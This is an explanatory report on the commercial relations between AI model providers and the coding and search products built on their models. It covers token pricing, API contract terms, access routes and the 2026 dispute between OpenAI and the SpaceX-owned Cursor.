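# How AI model developers and the coding and search products built on their models cooperate and compete

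## Model makers, product companies and what passes between them

AI coding assistants and AI search tools run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write prose and code. Training one of the best models costs so much that few companies do it. Many more companies build products on these models, and most of them rent the model from one of those few. The companies that rent out models also sell their own coding and search tools, so a company can compete for subscribers with the supplier of its model.

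A *model provider* is a company that trains large general-purpose models and sells access to them, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. A *product company*, such as the search service Perplexity, sells a coding or search product that runs at least partly on models it buys from a model provider. A *first-party product* is a finished product that a model provider itself sells, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Several of the companies below fill more than one of these roles.

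### The companies

| Company | What it is | What it sells as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer of the Claude models and of Claude Code | Models and products |
| OpenAI | Developer of the GPT models, of ChatGPT with its search function, and of the coding tool Codex | Models and products |
| Google | Owner of the largest search engine, of the Gemini models, of a cloud computing business and of the coding tool Antigravity | Models and products |
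| Microsoft and GitHub | Microsoft owns GitHub, the code-hosting site that makes the assistant GitHub Copilot | Products, and access to models (largely other companies') through its Azure cloud |
| SpaceX with xAI | Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed xAI and its Grok models in February 2026 | Models and products |
| Cursor | A code editor and coding assistant, part of SpaceX since August 2026 | Products, with some models of its own inside them |
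| Cognition and Windsurf | Cognition makes the coding tool Devin and bought the code editor Windsurf in July 2025 | Products |
| Perplexity | A search service that answers questions in prose, with links to web pages | Mainly products |

SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" at the end of November 2026. The older name is still clearer, because nearly everything of note happened under it and xAI had already used the new name for a separate tool that programmers run from a text terminal (xAI, *Introducing Grok Build*). When SpaceX released the model Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed Grok Build and Cursor as two different places to use it.

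### A coding request

Suppose a developer at a company asks Cursor to fix a checkout page that charges tax twice. The company pays Cursor $30, $100 or $200 a month for the developer's seat, depending on how much use it includes.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open the project itself. It relies for everything else on the *harness*, the software around it that gives it instructions, tools, files and memory. Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese-language edition of its security page, explains how Cursor's harness finds the right files. Cursor cuts the code into chunks in advance and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places similar pieces of code close together. Turbopuffer, a database company, stores these lists. When the request arrives, Cursor computes its embedding too, and Turbopuffer returns the locations of the nearest chunks. The editor reads those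 chunks from the developer's machine and sends them to Cursor's servers, most of which run on Amazon's cloud, where Cursor assembles the full prompt. Cursor is responsible for the work up to this point and pays Amazon and Turbopuffer for their parts in it.

The prompt then goes to a model through an *API*, the interface through which one program sends requests to a model and is billed for them. Usage is billed by the *token*, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one; "charge tax once" is about three tokens. The model usually takes several steps to answer. It may request the tax function, which the harness fetches, and then propose an edit, which the harness applies before running the tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. A model that runs in a loop like this, using tools and receiving the results until the task is done, is an *agent*.

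Cloud computing provides the chips on which the model runs. Cursor reaches Gemini through Google's cloud, where Google supplies both the model and the machines. For its own models, Cursor has rented capacity from Fireworks, Baseten and Together, three companies that specialise in running models for others.

A worked example shows who gets the money when a developer uses Claude Opus 5.5 in Cursor. The harness sends 100,000 tokens of instructions and code in its first call and resends them in nine more, and the model writes 10,000 tokens in all. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists the model at $5 per million tokens to write to a cache, $0.20 to read from the cache and $20 for output. The first call therefore costs $0.50, the nine rereadings $0.18 and the output $0.20, for a total of $0.88, ignoring the small amount of text that each step adds. Anthropic's API has the same list prices. For teams,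 Cursor's *Models & Pricing* adds $0.25 per million tokens, including cached tokens, on most models from other companies, so Cursor collects about another $0.25. Large buyers negotiate their own contracts, however, so the amount Anthropic receives may differ from the list price that the developer's employer pays.

If the developer had picked Grok 4.7, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit, the work would have counted against the weekly allowance included in the seat price. No rival model provider would have earned anything from it.

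Other product companies pass on the cost differently. Zed, another code editor, adds 10%. For example, one hour of cache storage for Claude Fable 5.2 costs $16.00 per million tokens from Anthropic and $17.60 through Zed. According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, Copilot subscribers who have used up their plan's allowance pay by the token, in credits worth one cent each. GitHub's rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex are the same as Cursor's listed rates.

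This chain has two common variations. One is *own-key access*, in which the user enters a personal API key from a model developer such as OpenAI and pays that developer directly for the tokens. This changes the billing more than the route the request takes. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, such requests still go through Cursor's servers, because it builds the final prompt there, and on team plans its charge per token still applies. The other is *routing*, in which software chooses which model answers each request. Cursor offers teams a router that weighs cost against ability. It also reroutes requests for safety reasons, sending a request to Claude Opus if it trips a security guardrail on one of Anthropic's Fable models, according to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*.

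### A search request

A search product also needs a *web index*, a stored and ranked copy of web pages from which it draws its results. Google's is the best known. A model on its own has only what it learned in training, so it needs recent pages to answer a question about this week's interest rate decision.

In the usual sequence, the user asks a question in ordinary language, and the harness has a model turn it into one or more short search queries, which it sends to the index. The index returns pages or extracts, the harness pastes them into a prompt, and a model writes an answer with links to the pages it drew on. Subscribers or advertisers pay the product company. The product company pays the model provider for tokens, the cloud company for servers and, unless it has built its own index, the index's owner for searches.

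Coding tools follow the same steps. When a Cursor user asks for a web search, a separate language model reads the message, the conversation so far and the open file, and decides what to look up. Cursor then sends the query to Exa, a search company. Because the query may contain traces of the user's code, Cursor lists Exa as a subprocessor, an outside firm that handles customers' data.

Model providers also buy access to search indexes. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison confirmed from Anthropic's list of subprocessors that its search features used the index of Brave, a small browser and search company. Anthropic was then a customer of Brave, just as product companies are customers of Anthropic. Google is the exception among the companies here because it owns a leading index and leading models and offers search to the public.

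### Supplier, customer and rival at once

The relation between Anthropic and SpaceX shows how far the roles can overlap:

```
Anthropic    --- Claude models ------>  SpaceX (for Cursor)
Anthropic    <-- computing power -----  SpaceX (data centres)
Claude Code  <-- same customers ----->  Cursor
Claude       <-- same customers ----->  Grok
```

Each line makes commercial sense on its own. SpaceX has chips that Anthropic needs, Anthropic has models that Cursor's users ask for, and both companies want to sell programmers a coding tool. But the lines also affect one another. The market research firm IDC pointed out in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, yet kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought it. IDC suggested that Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computing power explains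 the difference, which is plausible but remains an analyst's inference.

Cursor's ties to Microsoft are older and get less attention. Its editor is a modified copy of Visual Studio Code, an open-source program that Microsoft maintains, and some of Cursor's secondary servers have run on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft also owns GitHub Copilot, which competes with Cursor.

For a product company, the most important overlap is having a model supplier that also sells a competing product. In June, IDC (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as holding a "dual role" at Cursor, because they supplied much of what it ran on and competed with it through Claude Code and Codex. That gave them influence over Cursor's costs, the timing of its releases and how fast the underlying models improved. It also meant that Cursor's sales could grow faster than its margins, because each additional request added to what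 it paid for the same expensive APIs.

### What each side wants

A model provider wants revenue first. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains that training a model is a large fixed expense and running it costs little by comparison, so the average cost per unit falls as sales grow. A product company with many users helps spread the training expense. The paper was written before agents were common. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, so running costs matter more now than the paper implies. Vipra and Korinek also warned that model makers could extend their market power into the products built on their models.

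OpenAI also wants its models to be widely available. Even when it gave notice in August 2026 that it would stop supplying Cursor, it wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it cared about "our models being broadly available for developers". When the two sides settled in December, OpenAI emphasized that the new agreement would bring its Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

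Feedback is the third thing that passes between them, and a model provider gets less of it through a product company than it would from users of its own tool. Someone who uses Claude Code deals with Anthropic directly. Cursor may pass on prompts and limited usage data to the provider whose model a user selects, but only if the user has switched off Cursor's privacy mode and opened the account after 15 October 2025. More than half of Cursor's users had privacy mode on when the company wrote its security page.

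The product company wants capable models without paying to train them. It can offer a new model soon after release, having spent nothing to develop it, and can offer several providers' models side by side, which a model maker's own product usually does not. A middle course between buying access to a model and training one from scratch is to post-train an open-weight model. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that training sets, others can download, run and train further under a licence. Cursor lists one from a Chinese developer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at $0.30 per million input tokens. *Post-training* means training an existing model further for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A coding company might give such a model thousands of bugs to fix and reward the fixes that pass the tests. Computing power is still a constraint.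 When Cursor announced that it had joined SpaceX, it said access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

Product companies can also train their own models on the outputs of a provider's model, often against the provider's wishes. This technique, called *distillation*, can transfer part of the first model's ability without access to its parameters. For example, a developer could collect a rival model's worked solutions to coding problems and train a cheaper model to imitate them. OpenAI cited this danger when it moved to stop supplying Cursor, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms in this way. IDC noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

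### Words for contracts, markets and money

OpenAI's contract with Cursor had a *change-of-control clause*, which lets one party end a contract if another company buys the other party. The clause gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after SpaceX bought Cursor.

A *margin squeeze* occurs when the gap between a supplier's wholesale price and its own retail price is too small for an equally efficient rival to cover its other costs. Suppose a model provider charges product companies $18 for the tokens a typical developer uses in a month, and sells its own coding tool, with the same use included, for $20. A rival that matches that price has $2 left for everything else. If even a well-run company needs $5, the rival loses money on each such customer, however good its product.

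*Foreclosure* occurs when a supplier shuts rivals out of a market by denying them an input they need or making it worse. For example, a provider would clearly be foreclosing rivals if it had the only model good enough for serious coding and withdrew it from every editor except its own. If several comparable models were on sale, withdrawing one might do rivals little harm.

*Run-rate revenue* is recent revenue, usually from one month, scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $50 million in November has run-rate revenue of $600 million, even if customers leave in December. Young companies like to quote the figure because, while they are growing, it is higher than the annual revenue in their accounts.

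### Timeline

The dispute over Cursor began with a purchase and ended, for now, with a new supply agreement. Constantin (2026) reported most of the dates from 2026 in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

- June 2025: Anthropic restricts Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI is trying to buy Windsurf.
- February 2026: SpaceX absorbs xAI and with it the Grok models.
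- April 2026: Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit announce a partnership to train models.
- 14 August 2026: SpaceX completes its $60 billion purchase of Cursor.
- 28 August 2026: OpenAI gives notice that it will stop supplying Cursor and proposes 12 November as the last day, a deadline it later extends.
- 2 December 2026: OpenAI and SpaceX announce an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX has just renamed Grok Build.

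## Getting access to a model: the routes and the contract terms

A product company can get a model in four ways, which differ most in who can stop the supply.

| Route | Price | Reliability | Who handles the data | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API access | List price, or a negotiated rate for a large commitment | Shared machines with rate limits, unless the buyer reserves capacity | Product company and model provider | Model provider |
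| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company's price, on the same bill as servers | The cloud company's own capacity and limits | Product company and cloud company, on terms that vary by service | Cloud company or model provider |
| Own-key access | The user pays the model provider | The limits of the user's own account | Usually the product company as well as the model provider | Model provider |
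| Hosting an open-weight model | Rented chips, or a hosting company's price per token | Depends on whoever runs the machines | Product company or its host | A host can stop hosting, but nobody can recall the model |

With direct access, a company's requests share machines with everyone else's, so the provider sets *rate limits*, which cap the requests or tokens an account can send per minute. A larger buyer can reserve capacity, paying for a fixed amount of throughput even if some goes unused. Suppose a reservation costs $30,000 a month and can process tokens that would cost $50,000 at list price. It saves money only if the company uses more than 60% of the capacity, which is hard when most of its users are in nearby time zones and demand falls at night.

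A customer can also owe the rest of its minimum commitment after its access to a model ends. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, the customer must pay any unpaid part immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it for cause. The Grok models now come from SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the SpaceX company that took over xAI's business contracts. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), a customer that ends the agreement without cause still owes its minimum commitment, while SpaceXSI can end the agreement on 30 days' notice if it refunds unused prepayments.

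Resale through cloud companies is a large business. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reported that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google, and 48% in the first nine months of 2026. Customers buy this way mainly for convenience, since a company whose servers already run on Amazon's cloud can add Claude to the same bill. They may still be bound by the model provider's rules. Anthropic (2024) applied its ban on building competing products to Claude on Google Cloud, and an undated copy of its terms for Bedrock, Amazon's model service, has the same ban.

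With own-key access, the product company no longer loses money on heavy users, but it gives up any margin on their tokens. The arrangement can survive a break between the two companies. After OpenAI gave notice to Cursor in August, developers could still enter their own OpenAI keys there, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). But the arrangement seems to depend on OpenAI's tolerance. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars customers from transferring API keys to a third party, and a user who pastes a key into Cursor arguably does that, since the request goes through Cursor's servers. Different rules apply to using monthly subscription logins in outside tools.

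Using an open-weight model is the only route where no supplier can withdraw the model, provided the company keeps to the licence. If one host raises its prices, the company can move the same model to another host. But the company must either manage capacity and outages itself or trust a host with its customers' code, and it usually has to accept a less capable model than the newest closed ones.

### The standard contracts

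Cursor had a custom agreement with OpenAI, which described such contracts as its usual practice with large partners. Smaller buyers mostly accept the published terms, which for the other providers are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and SpaceXSI's terms of 27 October 2026. OpenAI has revised its agreement since May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, dates the revision to December 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone signing now should check the newer text against the OpenAI column below.

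| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google, Gemini API | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a competing product | Not without Anthropic's approval | No general ban | No general ban, but strict limits on search results | No ban in the enterprise terms themselves |
| Training other models | No competing models | No competing models, with two exceptions | No competing models | No AI systems at all on its outputs, unless the order form allows it |
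| Provider's training on customer data | No | Only if the customer agrees | Not on paid services; yes on most free ones | No, subject to disclosures and the customer's settings |
| Notice of a price change | 30 days | 14 days | 30 days, unless Google specifies otherwise | The order form sets the price |
| Provider's right to leave without cause | On 30 days' notice | None during the agreed term | Not in the Gemini terms | On 30 days' notice |
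| Passing the contract to a buyer of the company | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes, on 30 days' notice | Not in the Gemini terms | Yes, without consent |

Gemini customers also accept the general Google APIs Terms of Service, which contain conditions that the Gemini terms leave out.

### Competing products

Anthropic's contract bars customers from using its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", but does not define "competing". Anthropic sells a coding agent, so on a literal reading any customer that builds one on Claude breaches the contract. But the contract also lets customers use Claude to power their own products, and Anthropic supplies Claude to several well-known coding tools. In practice, Anthropic therefore decides which competing products to approve or tolerate.

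Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice even without the ban, but the ban lets it act faster. If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the ban, it may suspend access, and it promises only reasonable efforts to give notice. The customer could also lose legal protection, because Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that Claude's outputs infringe copyright only for paid use that complies with the terms.

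Anthropic had wider contractual grounds for dropping Cursor than OpenAI or Google, whose published bans concern competing models and not competing products in general. State of AI claimed in August 2026 that Anthropic's grounds were the widest of any leading model developer, but xAI's older *Terms of Service* for businesses were wider because they covered similar products as well as competing ones. They barred customers from using xAI's services to help develop "any product or service similar to or competitive with any Service", unless xAI approved it in the order form.

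SpaceXSI's October terms have no such clause, so Anthropic's ban on products is now the broadest of the four. However, SpaceXSI's customers must also follow a separate Acceptable Use Policy, which could contain its own restrictions. As of April 2026, xAI's *Terms of Service* for consumers also barred using Grok to develop competing services.

Google's terms come close to a product ban for grounding, an API feature that bases answers on Google Search results. A customer may not "cache, frame, syndicate, resell, analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" those results, use the links to build an index, or track which ones users click. A search company could therefore use grounding to serve users, but not to learn how to replace Google. The customer must also show Google's search suggestions next to the answer and may not mix in other content without written permission.

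### Training and customer data

SpaceXSI has the broadest ban on using its models' output to train other models. A coding company might, for example, want to train a small model to sort bug reports by urgency, using labels from a large model. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows this if the company keeps the small model to itself, because it makes an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data. The other exception covers customising OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's services. Anthropic's customers may train such a sorter if it does not compete with Anthropic. To train the sorter on labels from a SpaceXSI model, the company would need permission in its order form.

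Whether a provider trains on a customer's data depends largely on whether the customer pays. On Google's unpaid service, Google may use prompts and answers to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. On the paid service, Google does not use prompts and answers or have people review them for product improvement, but it logs prompts for a limited time to detect misuse. The paid service's data rules also cover free use by developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but a company offering a product to users there must use the paid service. Google also bars products that people under 18 are likely to use, which would rule out a coding tutor for schools.

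SpaceXSI promises not to train on customers' content, "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". A buyer should check those settings before making the same promise to its own customers.

### Rate limits, prices and retirement

Anthropic's terms have no clause on rate limits, so they guarantee no particular throughput. OpenAI bars customers from configuring its services to avoid usage limits, which would probably rule out spreading traffic over several accounts. SpaceXSI may throttle or block requests without notice if it reasonably believes that a customer or its users have broken its use rules. A company that needs a certain number of tokens per minute at busy times has to get that number into its order form.

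Anthropic's commercial terms also have no clause on model retirement. Providers generally publish retirement dates in their technical documentation, which they can revise without renegotiating a contract. The closest remedy in OpenAI's agreement covers updates that materially reduce what the service can do. OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas found the same right in the 2026 version. Five business days is short for a company that must test its harness on another model before deciding, and the right to leave is of little use to a customer that wants the old model back.

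### Notice and change of control

Either side can end Anthropic's or SpaceXSI's standard contract without giving a reason, so neither provider needs a change-of-control clause to drop a customer that a rival has bought. Anthropic's rule on transferring the contract matters more when a buyer takes over a company's assets than when it buys the shares, because after a share purchase the same company usually remains the customer and the contract doesn't need to be transferred.

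OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, by contrast, can pass to a successor and doesn't let OpenAI leave without cause during the agreed term. Under terms like those, OpenAI would have had to show a breach by Cursor or wait for the term to end. The custom clause in its contract with Cursor let it leave sooner, with at most 76 days' notice.

Users of a coding product rarely see these contracts. State of AI recommended that users ask their vendor three things in writing: whether its suppliers can end their contracts if the vendor is sold, how much notice those suppliers must give, and which models the vendor has secured by contract. The last question is the most useful, because a vendor can list twenty models without a firm commitment from any supplier.

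### Staged access

The published terms also do not guarantee customers access to each new model on its release day. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.7 generally available but restricted another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners under its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it wanted defenders to use it before attackers could.

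OpenAI gave a related reason for withholding Astra from Cursor. State of AI reported that OpenAI had said in August it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. In its post about the decision, OpenAI wrote that more capable models gave it a new level of accountability for how customers used them. It therefore withheld new models immediately but kept supplying existing ones until the cutoff date. State of AI concluded that such capability levels were becoming "a commercial gate". OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold Astra from a competitor, but that does not make the safety concern false. The December agreement, which covers Astra, shows at least that OpenAI thought its concerns about SpaceX could be resolved.

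Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, built an economic model of what happens when a provider serves its rivals worse than itself, and extended it to cases like Glasswing. It starts from a simple equation for the quality of a finished product:

```
Q = αq + (1 − α)e
```

Here *q* is the quality of the model service a company receives, *e* is the effort it puts into its own software, and α is the share of the product's quality that comes from the model service. Suppose all three run from 0 to 1 and α is 0.7. If a favoured partner gets service worth 0.9 and everyone else gets 0.7, the others lose 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, in product quality. To make up that loss, a company would have to raise *e* by 0.14 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.47. A company starting at 0.5 would therefore need to reach about 0.97, close to the maximum.

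In Besanson's model, worse service also discourages that effort, because a company with a weaker product has to earn back the investment from fewer customers. A gap in access to the best models can last longer than ordinary poor service, because competition among suppliers of older models does not close it.

The model has only one provider, however. Besanson acknowledges that companies able to switch providers easily are less exposed, and that the estimates for individual firms rest partly on judgement. A coding product waiting for access to a restricted model can offer a comparable one if another provider sells it. Otherwise, its users have a reason to move to a tool that has the restricted model.

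Early access can bring legal risks and limits on use for a product company. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that preview and early-access services come "as-is", without the usual legal protection against copyright claims or a promise that they will become generally available. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2025), since replaced, barred commercial or production use of preview models on its cloud unless Google permitted it. A partner may therefore be able to test a new model for weeks without being free to build a product on it.

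A provider may also keep a model for its own staff, since the published terms do not oblige it to sell every model it trains. Engineers who build Claude Code or Codex could then write and test the software with a stronger model that product companies cannot buy access to. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much this matters unless providers disclose how their product teams use such models.

### One contract, clause by clause

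Suppose three people run a company that sells an agent for repairing failing software tests. Its 2,000 subscribers pay $40 each, or $80,000 a month in total. Of that, the company pays Anthropic $44,000 for tokens under the standard terms and spends $30,000 on everything else, which leaves $6,000.

| Clause | What it means for the company | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Services (A.1) | It may sell a product that runs on Claude | None |
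| Customer content (B) | It owns Claude's outputs, and Anthropic may not train on them | None, and it can advertise this |
| Use restrictions (D.4) | Its agent plausibly competes with Claude Code | Severe |
| Publicity (G) | Anthropic may name it as a customer unless it opts out | Slight |
| Fees (H.1) | Anthropic can raise prices within 30 days | Serious |
| Termination (I.2) | It may have 30 days to move every user to another model | Severe |
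| Suspension (I.3) | Access may stop without advance notice or compensation | Worst of all |
| Liability (L.3) | It cannot recover lost profits or the cost of a replacement | Serious |
| Assignment (M.4) | It needs consent to transfer the contract to a buyer | Slight until the owners want to sell |
| Entire agreement (M.9) | Earlier assurances from a salesperson do not count | Serious if it relied on one |

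The ban on competing products and the suspension clause are worst in combination. The company risks suspension from its first day, however well it behaves, because its product does part of what Claude Code does. Anthropic may also suspend access for reasons unrelated to the customer, such as a failure by one of Anthropic's own vendors or a legal change that makes the service much more expensive to provide. If the company refunded its subscribers for a ten-day suspension, it would give back about $27,000 and save less than $15,000 in tokens. Anthropic's liability is normally capped at the past year's fees, but it accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

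A price rise would hurt the company more slowly. A 15% increase would add $6,600 a month to the token bill, more than the whole surplus, and the company could not pass it on to subscribers who had already paid for a year. The contract is also ambiguous about when new rates start. They take effect at the earlier of 30 days after Anthropic posts them "or Customer otherwise receives Notice", so Anthropic could argue that an email makes them effective immediately.

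If the company can get only one change, it should ask Anthropic to approve its agent by name in an amendment that both sides sign. That would remove the easiest ground for suspension. Next, it should ask for a longer notice period, because moving an agent to another model involves rewriting instructions and repeating tests. A customer that spends $44,000 a month may well get neither, but the company would at least learn from a refusal how much it can rely on Claude before it sells another annual plan.

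On paper, OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would suit this company better. It has no general ban on competing products, it can be transferred to a buyer if the company is sold, and OpenAI cannot terminate it without cause during the agreed term. But the company would get only 14 days' notice of a change in list prices, so it would want the order form to fix its rates. It would also want the form to set a term at least as long as the annual plans it sells.

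## Pricing a product when the supplier also sells a finished one

Subscribers who pay the same price can cost a product company very different amounts. At current list prices, the same 300 requests cost about $13 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $72 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company needs to know these costs to judge whether it can afford to match its supplier's own plan.

### What one request costs

Model providers charge separately for new input, cached input and output. Cached input is text the provider has already processed and kept for a short time, such as the harness's instructions and the earlier conversation, and it costs much less than new input.

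```
cost = new input    × input price
     + cached input × cache-read price
     + output       × output price
```

Claude Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A modest request with 10,000 new input tokens, 40,000 cached tokens and 2,000 output tokens therefore cost $0.030 + $0.012 + $0.030, or $0.072. Output made up only 4% of the tokens but 42% of the cost. If a subscriber on a $20 monthly plan sent 300 of these requests in a month, the model fees came to $21.60, so the company lost $1.60 before paying for servers or staff.

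The table below prices the same request at current rates, which come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, from OpenAI and, for Grok 4.7, from Cursor.

| Model | Input | Cache read | Output | One request | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.0024 | $0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.044 | $13.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.048 | $14.40 |
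| Grok 4.7 | $2 | $0.50 | $6 | $0.052 | $15.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.088 | $26.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.168 | $50.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | $0.24 | $72.00 |

Output is cheaper on Grok 4.7 than on Sonnet 5.5, but the request costs more on Grok because cache reads cost five times as much. Agents reread the same text at every step, so a buyer who compares only input and output prices can easily pick the more expensive model.

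Anthropic also charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text in the cache for five minutes, which raises the cost of the Sonnet 5.5 request from $0.044 to $0.049. If the developer pauses long enough for the cache to expire, the harness has to send all 50,000 input tokens again at the higher rate. Even an ordinary request then costs $0.145, about three times as much.

Some requests cost more because they are bigger. The checkout repair in the earlier example cost $0.88 on Opus 5.5, ten times as much as this request on the same model. List prices can also change. Anthropic planned to raise prices to $3 for input and $15 for output on 1 September 2026, then cancelled the increase. A request can also cost more when the price per token stays the same. Cursor warns that Claude Sonnet 5 divides text differently from earlier models, so the same input may count as more tokens.

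### Flat plans, credits and usage billing

Suppose a company has three customers who use $5, $20 and $60 of tokens a month at API prices, so it pays its suppliers $85 a month. The table shows what each customer would pay under three kinds of billing.

| Customer's use | Flat $20 plan | $20 plan with $20 of credit, extra use at list price | Usage billing at list price plus 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20 | $20 | $5.50 |
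| $20 | $20 | $20 | $22 |
| $60 | $20 | $60 | $66 |
| Left for the company | −$25 | $15 | $8.50 |

Customers like the flat plan because they know the bill in advance, but the company loses money if it attracts too many heavy users. With credits, the company's surplus comes entirely from the light user, who pays for $15 of tokens and never uses them. Usage billing carries the least risk for the company, but customers find it the hardest to budget for.

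A flat plan with a fixed number of requests encourages customers to ask for more work in each request, because renaming a variable uses as much of the allowance as rewriting a module. In the Cursor forum thread *Pricing feedback/clarity*, one customer advised others on such a plan to make every task "as massive as possible".

On 1 June 2026, GitHub replaced monthly Copilot subscribers' request allowances with credit. The $10 Pro plan now includes $10 of credit and the $39 Pro+ plan includes $39 (GitHub, 2026). Annual subscribers kept their request allowance until their plans expired, but GitHub began counting each use of a model as more requests. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, the whole market is moving towards charging for both access and use.

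Customers have noticed that this shifts risk onto them. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported in June 2026 that, according to a consultant, one finance chief had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The case is extreme and second-hand, but it helps explain why corporate buyers now ask for spending caps.

Anthropic still sells flat-rate plans to individuals. The weekly limit on its Max plan is five times the Pro plan's limit, and the limit on its Ultra plan is ten times the Pro plan's. Max and Ultra subscribers can use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable, the most expensive model. Because Anthropic gives these limits as multiples and not in tokens, an outsider has to measure what a plan is worth at API prices.

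### Cursor's price changes

Until June 2025, Cursor's $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month. Cursor said it dropped the count because the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). From 16 June, the plan instead included at least $20 of model use at API prices, according to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*. Cursor also removed its limit on tool calls per request and allowed unlimited use of Auto, a mode in which Cursor chooses the model.

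This was a large cut for some customers. Amplifying, which compares the costs of coding tools, estimated that the new allowance gave a median user about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, less than half the old number. Each request therefore cost roughly $0.09, a little more than the $0.072 in the example. A median user of GPT-5, a cheaper model, still got about 500 requests.

Some customers learned of the change from their bills. In July Cursor (2025) apologised for communicating it badly and offered full refunds of unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July, but it kept the new pricing. Willison thought investors might be about to stop subsidising tokens, and noticed that Cursor and Anthropic had both settled on a $200 plan with 20 times the usage of the $20 one. Few engineers could justify paying for two $200 plans, so they would tend to stay with the first one they chose.

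Cursor then extended the new pricing to teams. For renewals after 15 September 2025, it gave each team member $20 of use, calculated at API list prices plus a per-token fee, which it still charges teams (Cursor, 2025). Cursor said the fee paid for indexing customers' code and running tools.

Some companies on older contracts still paid per request. In 2026 Cursor moved the newest models on those plans to Max Mode, which costs the API price plus 20%. In the forum thread *Frontier Models Moving to Max Mode for Legacy Team/Enterprise Plans*, customers complained that Cursor had not emailed them first, and one wrote that their organisation had started moving to Claude Code that day. By March, Fortune (2026) was describing Claude Code as Cursor's main problem, even though 67% of the Fortune 500 used Cursor.

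The largest known price increases came when big customers renewed their contracts. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) relays several cases from The Information, a technology news outlet. In one, an IT consulting firm had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences, and Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million to renew them for the same usage. The firm negotiated the price down to $250,000.

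| | Per year | Per licence per month |
|---|---|---|
| Old contract | $200,000 | $21 |
| Cursor's first offer | $1,500,000 | $156 |
| Agreed price | $250,000 | $26 |

The drug maker Sanofi and the security company Druva faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. Sanofi's chief digital officer said the company might not renew, because "I get a better deal with Claude Code". The consulting firm expected to pay Anthropic at least $10 million in 2026, after paying it almost nothing in 2025. That is 40 times its Cursor bill, so the firm can't have moved to Anthropic to spend less overall. Its staff probably used Claude far more, and perhaps for more than coding.

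Cursor also tried to steer customers towards cheaper models. In June 2026, it gave each team seat a separate allowance for Composer, its own model, and for Auto (*Improvements to Teams Pricing*, 2026). Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's rates.

After SpaceX bought Cursor, SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (12 October 2026) announced a bundle of Cursor, the Grok chatbot and premium features on the social network X for $8 to $200 a month. New subscribers get an allowance for Cursor's and SpaceX's own models but pay list price for every token from Claude, GPT or Gemini. The $8 plan doesn't offer outside models. Existing subscribers could keep their old plans, which mostly include some use of outside models, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*. New individual subscribers therefore face the same choice in Cursor as they do under Anthropic's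 pricing, between the seller's own models at a flat price and a rival's by the token.
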